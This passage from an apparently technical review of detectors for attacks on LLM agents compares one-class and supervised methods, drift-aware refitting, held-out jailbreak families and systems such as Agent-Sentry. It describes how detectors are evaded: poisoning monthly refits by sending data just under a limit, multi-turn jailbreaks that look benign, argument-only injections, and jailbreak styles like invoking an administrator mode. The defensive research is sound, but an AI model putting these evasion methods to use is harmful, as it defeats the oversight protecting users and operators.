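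The simplest way to keep up with change is to refit the detector on a schedule, using recent runs that raised no alarm. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on chatbot prompts. Their data contain 19,650 benign prompts and 3,900 jailbreaks from ten months of 2023. The detector was a supervised classifier trained on both kinds of prompt, so the study is only indirect evidence about one-class detectors of agent attacks.

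The miss rate of a classifier trained on the first month's labels rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The researchers then retrained it every week, treating its own predictions as correct labels. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Human-labelled data at the start | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on human labels |
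|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

The classifier's own labels were as good as human ones given a month of labelled data, but clearly worse given only a week. Retraining monthly instead of weekly lowered the detection rate to 95.6%, about the same as never retraining. Piet and colleagues attribute the method's success to slow change in the jailbreaks. That pace was partly simulated, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks were sampled from 76 prompts on a sharing site according to users' votes.

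Even after self-training, the classifier performed poorly on very different attacks. It caught only 14% of the successful jailbreaks from one automated method and 10% from another, both absent from its training data.

The study also assumed that attackers would not try to manipulate the detector. If the operator refits the detector with the 130 KB limit each month on the runs it accepted, an attacker can raise the limit by always sending just under it. The limit levels off at about 142 KB if the attacker controls 5% of the runs, but keeps rising if the attacker controls 10%. In the second case, the detector accepts thefts of 200 KB after 11 refits, although the limit never rises by more than about 12 KB in a month.

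Refitting only on accepted runs can also cause the opposite problem. If each refit sets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1% of the runs accepted last time, the detector flags a little more normal behaviour after each refit. After 12 refits the false-positive rate is about 12%, even if neither the agent nor its users have changed.

*When Normality Shifts* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a detector needs to adapt to new normal data but may learn to treat anomalies as normal as it does so. A drift test can at least reveal that something has changed. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares histograms of old and new scores, then selects a small set of examples that best represent the difference. The test can't determine whether an attack or a software update caused the change, but a person could inspect the examples. The test should compare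 new runs with an original, carefully checked sample as well as with last month's runs, because monthly comparisons alone could miss the slow attack described above.

People therefore still have to review some of the data. Returning legitimate flagged runs to the training set prevents the range from shrinking, and checking a random sample of accepted runs may reveal attacks the detector has missed. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one attack if 1% of accepted runs are attacks, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are.

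Yu and colleagues tested ways of choosing which new logs to label and use for retraining. Retraining raised F1 by up to 27%, but the gain depended heavily on the selection method and the amount of data. In the jailbreak study, where the classifier labelled its own retraining data, retraining on only the most uncertain half of the data did slightly worse than not retraining at all. Uncertain cases are useful for a human to review, but a detector is most likely to mislabel them.

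Some changes are easier to handle because the operator knows about them in advance. *Adaptive anomaly detection via self-calibration and dynamic updating* (Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, 2009) lists expected changes to a system among the information that operators may have to give a detector. Before releasing a new model or tool, an agent's operator can run the agent with it on test tasks that use trusted emails and documents, then refit the detector on those runs. This gives the detector examples of the new behaviour before any attacker can influence them, although the test tasks won't cover everything that new users ask for.

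## What labelled attacks add

Refitting on recent benign runs keeps a one-class detector up to date, but it gives the detector no information about attacks. Many defenders have some recorded attacks from benchmarks, red teams or past incidents, and a detector trained without these may miss many attacks it could otherwise catch.

How much labelled attacks help a detector depends on which attacks come next. Suppose the labelled recordings show agents tricked into emailing secrets and deleting files. A supervised detector trained on them may recognise the next attempt to email a secret very well. To find out whether it would also notice a fraudulent refund, a researcher has to keep every refund attack out of training and test on them. Many evaluations instead split the recordings at random or hold out some of the user tasks, so the same types of attack appear in both training and testing.

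Labels can greatly improve detection of known attack types. In the web-agent experiment described earlier, a supervised probe detected injected banners almost perfectly, while the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance.

### Known attacks on new tasks

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Sultan Zavrak trained and tested supervised detectors on recordings of 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval. In the attacked sessions, the attacker had altered a tool call's arguments, its result, or both. The sessions cover 80 tasks, and no task appeared in both training and testing.

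Some detectors received only metadata: the name of each tool, the length of its result and a hash of its arguments, which is a number that doesn't convey their meaning. Others received the content of the arguments and results as sentence-encoder vectors. GraphSAGE, a graph network, also used links between consecutive calls and between calls that shared data.

| Detector | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
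| GraphSAGE | Metadata | 0.640 |
| GraphSAGE | Content | 0.917 |
| Neural network without a graph | Content | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 |
| XGBoost | Content | 0.975 |

Content mattered far more than the choice of model. Logistic regression matched GraphSAGE without using any links between calls, and two tree ensembles, random forest and XGBoost, beat both. One table in the paper attributes the metadata result to GraphSAGE, but another attributes it to GAT, a different graph network. GAT scored 0.891 with content, so the gap between content and metadata is about 25 points or more whichever model produced the metadata result.

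XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of benign sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacked, about a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

Zavrak also measured how much a random split inflates a detector's score. With metadata, GAT's AUROC was 0.898 on a random split and 0.640 on new tasks, a difference of 25.8 points. With content, it was 0.992 on a random split and 0.891 on new tasks. Each task uses its own set of tools, so a detector trained on other sessions of the same task can learn which tool patterns came with attacks in that task, but this doesn't help it detect attacks in a new task.

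Even the results on new tasks may be too high. Eight language models produced the benign sessions, but only one of them, glm-4-flash, produced the attacked ones, so a detector could partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal which model had produced a session, but could not rule out that the content did.

GraphSAGE did worst on attacks that changed only the arguments. It caught 36.8% of these, compared with 81.8% when only the results changed and 86.9% when both did. The 36.8% comes from 57 sessions in a single training run, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 26% to 50%. Only 7% of the recorded attacks were argument-only, and replacing one file path with another barely changes the sentence vector. The redirected email in the support-agent example would also be an argument-only attack, so labelled attacks may not help much with detecting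 it.

On ATBench, a more varied collection, no detector exceeded an AUROC of 0.784, even though they were trained and tested on the same types of attack. Training on labelled attacks therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, even of known types.

### Pre-training on benign runs

Zavrak also tested whether pretraining on benign sessions could reduce the need for labels. The first stage used only benign sessions. Zavrak made two altered copies of each session by masking 20% of the features and removing 20% of the links, then trained a GAT network to give both copies similar vectors. In the second stage, Zavrak added a classifier and trained the whole network on labelled benign and attacked sessions. The table compares this network with one trained only on the labelled data.

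| Share of labelled sessions used | AUROC with benign pre-training | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| 5% | 0.556 | 0.707 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.800 |
| 25% | 0.796 | 0.827 |
| 50% | 0.914 | 0.929 |
| 100% | 0.939 | 0.944 |

Pre-training gave no advantage at any of these levels. The results with few labels varied widely between test folds, so the exact gaps are uncertain. On two other datasets, pre-training gave at most a tiny benefit.

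This experiment shows only that these benign sessions were a poor starting point for supervised training. It is not evidence against one-class detection, because the final score comes from a classifier fitted to labelled attacks, and the second stage also changes what the network learned from benign sessions.

A one-class test would stop after the first stage, leave the network unchanged, and score each new session by its Mahalanobis distance from the benign ones. Zavrak reports no such detector. It might do badly too, since the first stage had only about 500 benign sessions to learn from, but the results in the table don't show whether it would.

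The dataset also has far more attacked sessions than benign ones. With 1% of the labels, the network would train on about 30 attacked sessions and only five benign ones. A real deployment would instead have thousands of benign runs and perhaps no attacks, and benign pre-training should help most under those conditions.

### Unusual requests and malicious ones

Attack examples can also help a detector tell strange but harmless requests from malicious ones. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) studies this with jailbreaks of chat models that accept images, so its results apply only indirectly to agents.

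Its main example of a one-class detector is JailDAM (Nian et al., 2025), which trains an autoencoder on benign inputs and flags inputs with high reconstruction error. When the benign test inputs came from the same dataset as the training inputs, JailDAM's AUROC was 0.913 and its precision 0.949. Adding questions about medical images and ordinary text instructions to the benign test set lowered AUROC to 0.706 and precision to 0.569. The medical questions had a slightly higher average reconstruction error (0.166) than the attacks (0.158), while familiar benign inputs averaged 0.099.

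The paper's own method uses attacks as well. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer of the model and trains a small network to reduce it to 256 numbers, keeping benign and malicious examples apart. The contrastive score is

distance to the nearest benign cluster − distance to the nearest malicious cluster

This is close to the likelihood ratio, as in TrajGuard. A medical question may be far from both kinds of cluster, and then the two distances roughly cancel. One version of the detector uses Mahalanobis distances and another uses nearest neighbours. The researchers also built a contrastive JailDAM by training a second autoencoder on attacks and subtracting its reconstruction error from the first autoencoder's.

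They tested all four detectors on a harder mixture of text and images, with benign inputs from datasets not used in training.

| Detector | Training data | AUROC | Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | Benign only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| Contrastive JailDAM | Benign and attacks | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| Contrastive nearest neighbours | Benign and attacks | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
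| Contrastive Mahalanobis | Benign and attacks | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both detectors use the same input features and the same type of network. Adding attacks raised AUROC by 12.6 points. The detectors in the last two rows also use the model's hidden states, and the comparison includes no one-class detector that does. On Nian and colleagues' easier test, a plain Mahalanobis distance from 414 benign examples reached an AUROC of 0.994 using the same model's hidden states. It is therefore unclear how much of the contrastive detectors' lead comes from attack data.

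Contrastive scoring reduced false alarms, but at a 2% attack rate, only about one in nine alarms from the Mahalanobis version would be correct.

### Attacks made to look benign

The contrastive detector was only 11.2% accurate on SafeMTData when it was trained without examples from that dataset. SafeMTData contains jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. Each request seems harmless, and the harmful purpose emerges gradually.

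*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* says the detector becomes a one-class test in this case, but the experiment seems to have kept the other kinds of jailbreak in the training data. If so, 11.2% is the result for a detector trained on some attacks and tested on a new type, and it is weak evidence about detectors trained only on benign data.

The failure occurs because the score is the distance to the nearest benign cluster minus the distance to the nearest known attacks. Suppose a multi-turn jailbreak lies 2 units from the nearest benign cluster and 8 units from the nearest known attacks. Its score is 2 − 8 = −6, which looks very safe. Using the known attacks makes detection worse here because it places the boundary about halfway between them and the benign data. A strict one-class detector with a threshold of 1.5 units would catch this jailbreak, but it would also flag many benign requests.

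The researchers then added as many as 50 examples from SafeMTData and tested each version on the same 100 conversations. Performance rose sharply with the first five to ten examples and levelled off at around five to 15. Precision on the original datasets stayed about the same.

A few labelled examples can help detect attacks that lie very close to benign data, as the earlier example of an injection that shifts one measurement among many shows. With 256 measurements and a shift of 4 in one of them, distance from the benign average again does little to distinguish attacks from benign inputs. The defender can instead average a few attack examples and score new inputs by how far they lie in the direction of that average.

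| Attack examples | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|
| None, using distance from the benign average | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.998 |

Labelled attacks help the detector learn which measurements distinguish attacks from benign inputs. They would not help if the attack and benign inputs overlapped in every measurement, as with the two landlord account numbers.

The paper offers a similar explanation, that the information relevant to safety occupies only a few dimensions. It derives a bound of about 44C examples for one type of attack, where C is an unknown constant. It then estimates C at 0.1 to 0.3 from the number of examples that worked in the experiment, so the bound didn't predict that number.

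A defender would first have to notice the new attack and collect those five to ten examples. Until then, the detector would miss most attacks of that type.

### Outlier exposure and Deep SAD

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, is a middle ground between one-class and supervised detection that predates language-model agents. The detector trains on normal data and on a large, varied set of outliers, which don't have to resemble the anomalies it will later need to catch. For an agent that handles refunds, the outliers could be recordings of coding and travel agents. They serve the same purpose as BlindGuard's pseudo-anomalies, but they are real data rather than random noise.

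Deep SAD, from Ruff and colleagues in 2020, extends Deep SVDD to use a small number of labelled anomalies. If there are n ordinary runs xᵢ and m known attacks aⱼ, training minimises

(1/(n + m)) [ Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σⱼ 1/‖φ(aⱼ) − c‖² ]

plus the usual penalty on large weights. The first sum pulls ordinary runs towards the centre c, and the second pushes known attacks away from it. With η = 1, an attack at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre adds 10 to the second sum, while one at a squared distance of 10 adds only 0.1. Even one labelled attack makes the collapse to a constant output very costly, because the attack would then land on the centre too.

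Deep SAD doesn't require attacks to resemble each other, so it should in principle depend less on known attack types than an ordinary classifier does. But it still uses the labelled attacks to learn which differences from benign behaviour matter, and those attacks may be a biased sample.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) gives an example of this bias using images of coloured digits. A classifier trained with outlier exposure, on varied but irrelevant outliers, reached an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained on a limited selection of the real anomalies reached only 0.75. Those anomalies included blue digits, and the second classifier learned to treat blue as abnormal, so it did badly on colours that were missing from its training data.

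*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) examined six deep detectors on three real-world datasets and found that labelled anomalies did not always improve performance. It measured the effect as relative scoring bias, the difference in performance between a detector and a reference detector. If the reference is the same detector trained without labelled anomalies, a negative value means the labels reduced performance. A defender can't calculate this value for an attack type that nobody has recorded.

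An agent's detector could pick up a similar bias. If every recorded attack ends with an email to an outside address, training may give a lot of weight to outside addresses and less to refunds or deleted files. Adding more attacks of the same kind would strengthen the bias.

### Holding out whole attack families

Some studies measure this risk by removing a whole type of attack from training. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, did so with jailbreak prompts for chat models. Their best classifier, a fine-tuned BERT language model, caught 98.3% of known types. They then held out one type at a time:

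| Held-out type | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 96% |
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Making an ethical argument | 92% |

This loss is small, but the first three types are closely related, and when one was held out, the classifier still trained on the other two. Making an ethical argument was the most distinctive strategy and the hardest to catch. Other classifiers had also assigned many of the type labels, with just over 80% accuracy, so some prompts of each held-out type probably remained in the training data.

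*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results for attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.9% to 100% of each of four held-out attack families and raised no false alarms. However, the benign test prompts came from the same pool as the benign training prompts, so a detector could do well on this test by recognising that pool and rejecting everything else.

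*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) suggests that a classifier can score higher when it is tested on datasets it was trained on. The paper combined 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and benign prompts, with about 105,000 samples. AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the classifier was tested on a dataset left out of training. When a dataset contains only attacks or only benign prompts, a classifier can label its samples correctly by recognising which dataset they came from.

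The text around an attack may matter more than whether the attack is new to the detector. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested 15 injection detectors on the results of agents' tool calls. The training data for one detector, PIGuard, included 53 of the 62 attacks in a collection called InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When the researchers placed the attacks inside tool results from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. Only nine of the attacks were new to it, so the difference means little. But training on labelled attacks gave PIGuard no visible benefit when those attacks appeared in a different setting.

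*ShieldNet* (2026) is closer to the problem of monitoring agents. It trains a small language model to detect malicious MCP tools from their network traffic, and leaves several attack techniques and categories of MCP server out of training. It reports near-perfect F1 scores and few false alarms on both familiar and unseen cases. The similar results are plausible if different techniques produce similar traffic, such as an upload to an unfamiliar server.

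None of these studies includes a one-class detector fitted on the same benign data, so they don't measure what a defender loses by not using labelled attacks. Two studies described earlier come closer to that comparison, but their results conflict. BlindGuard did better than the supervised detector it was compared with on memory attacks, which neither had trained on. In the study of system calls, the one-class network did far worse on held-out attack families than the best supervised detectors, though the supervised detectors also had better inputs.

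### Agent-Sentry

A defender can also combine detectors that need attack data with checks that don't. *Agent-Sentry* puts each action through up to three checks before the agent can carry it out:

1. XGBoost estimates the probability that the action is malicious from 17 features, such as the tools called earlier and the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it at 0.66 or above.
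2. If the result falls in between, a list of values from past benign runs can clear the action, provided that its sensitive arguments are on the list and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model judges whatever remains by comparing the action with the user's request.

The paper says the system learns a bound on benign behaviour from legitimate runs, but this describes only the second check. The first uses XGBoost, trained on labelled actions from 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful injections. An alternative version replaces XGBoost with rules, but it is also supervised, because the researchers wrote 11 simple tests by hand and then searched the labelled runs for combinations of results that distinguished attacks from benign actions.

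The runs come from seven agents, four from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, a benchmark that covers coding, shopping and everyday tasks. The researchers generated 757 new user tasks and 3,734 paraphrases for these agents.

| Test | First check | Benign runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, cross-validation | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| New tasks, cross-validation | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
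| Original benchmark tasks, unseen in fitting | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Original benchmark tasks, unseen in fitting | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Original benchmark tasks, fitted and tested on the same runs | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The paper's headline figures come from the last row, where the rules were developed using data that included the test runs. The results on unseen tasks are a better guide to a new deployment. XGBoost blocked over a third of benign runs on those tasks, so if 2% of runs were attacks, only about 5% of its blocks would stop an attack.

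In the original benchmarks, users often ask the agent to read a file and pay the bill, so the account number comes from the file. In the new tasks, users usually supply at least one payment detail themselves, so the system learned to flag payments whose details all came from a file. Training on labelled attacks did not prevent false alarms on unfamiliar benign work, which one-class detectors also raise.

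None of these tests holds out an attack family. The new tasks reuse the attackers' goals from the original benchmarks, so even the runs on unseen tasks involve goals used in fitting. A separate test varied the wording of the injection, and the share blocked stayed between 90.8% and 92.3%. This makes sense because the first check tests where values came from, not how the injection is worded.

In cross-validation with XGBoost, the first check settled 96.1% of decisions and the judge 3.1%. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone did nearly as well as the full system, allowing 98.0% of benign runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks, but the same model allowed only 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks with a basic prompt. Running the judge on every action also takes about 2.4 seconds per run, compared with 0.07 seconds for the full system.

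Agent-Sentry relies on the agent's own model to identify the source of each argument, and a hijacked model may identify the wrong one. The system checks whether the argument's value appears in the identified source, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Filtering first and judging later

Google offers a combined design as a commercial service. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes statistical tests and small machine-learning models that flag unusual sessions. A second layer applies "reasoning-based" analysis to the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and a third layer examines individual tool calls. The service works from logs after the fact, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but an attack may succeed before anyone sees the alarm.

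The overview doesn't include detection rates, false-alarm rates or a description of the first layer's training data. That layer could be a one-class detector, but the word "outliers" alone doesn't establish this. By contrast, Agent-Sentry's first layer learns from labelled attacks and can block an action immediately.

Having a language model check the runs that a one-class detector flags can remove most false alarms while keeping most detections. Suppose the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of benign runs, and the language model then confirms 95% of the flagged attacks and 10% of the flagged benign runs. Together they catch 85.5% of attacks and raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign runs. At a 2% attack rate, precision rises from 27% to 78%, and the language model reads only about 7% of runs. A judge like AlignmentCheck, the prompt that transferred well between benchmarks, would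 not need labelled attacks for training.

An attack that the first detector misses never reaches the judge. Agent-Sentry has the same weakness whenever XGBoost assigns an attack probability below 0.33.

A defender with a few recorded attacks could instead run both a one-class detector and a supervised one, and raise an alarm if either does. If each has a 1% false-positive rate, the combination flags at most 2% of benign runs, and an attack has to get past both detectors. Multi-turn jailbreaks like those in SafeMTData might still evade both, since they resemble ordinary requests more than any recorded attack.
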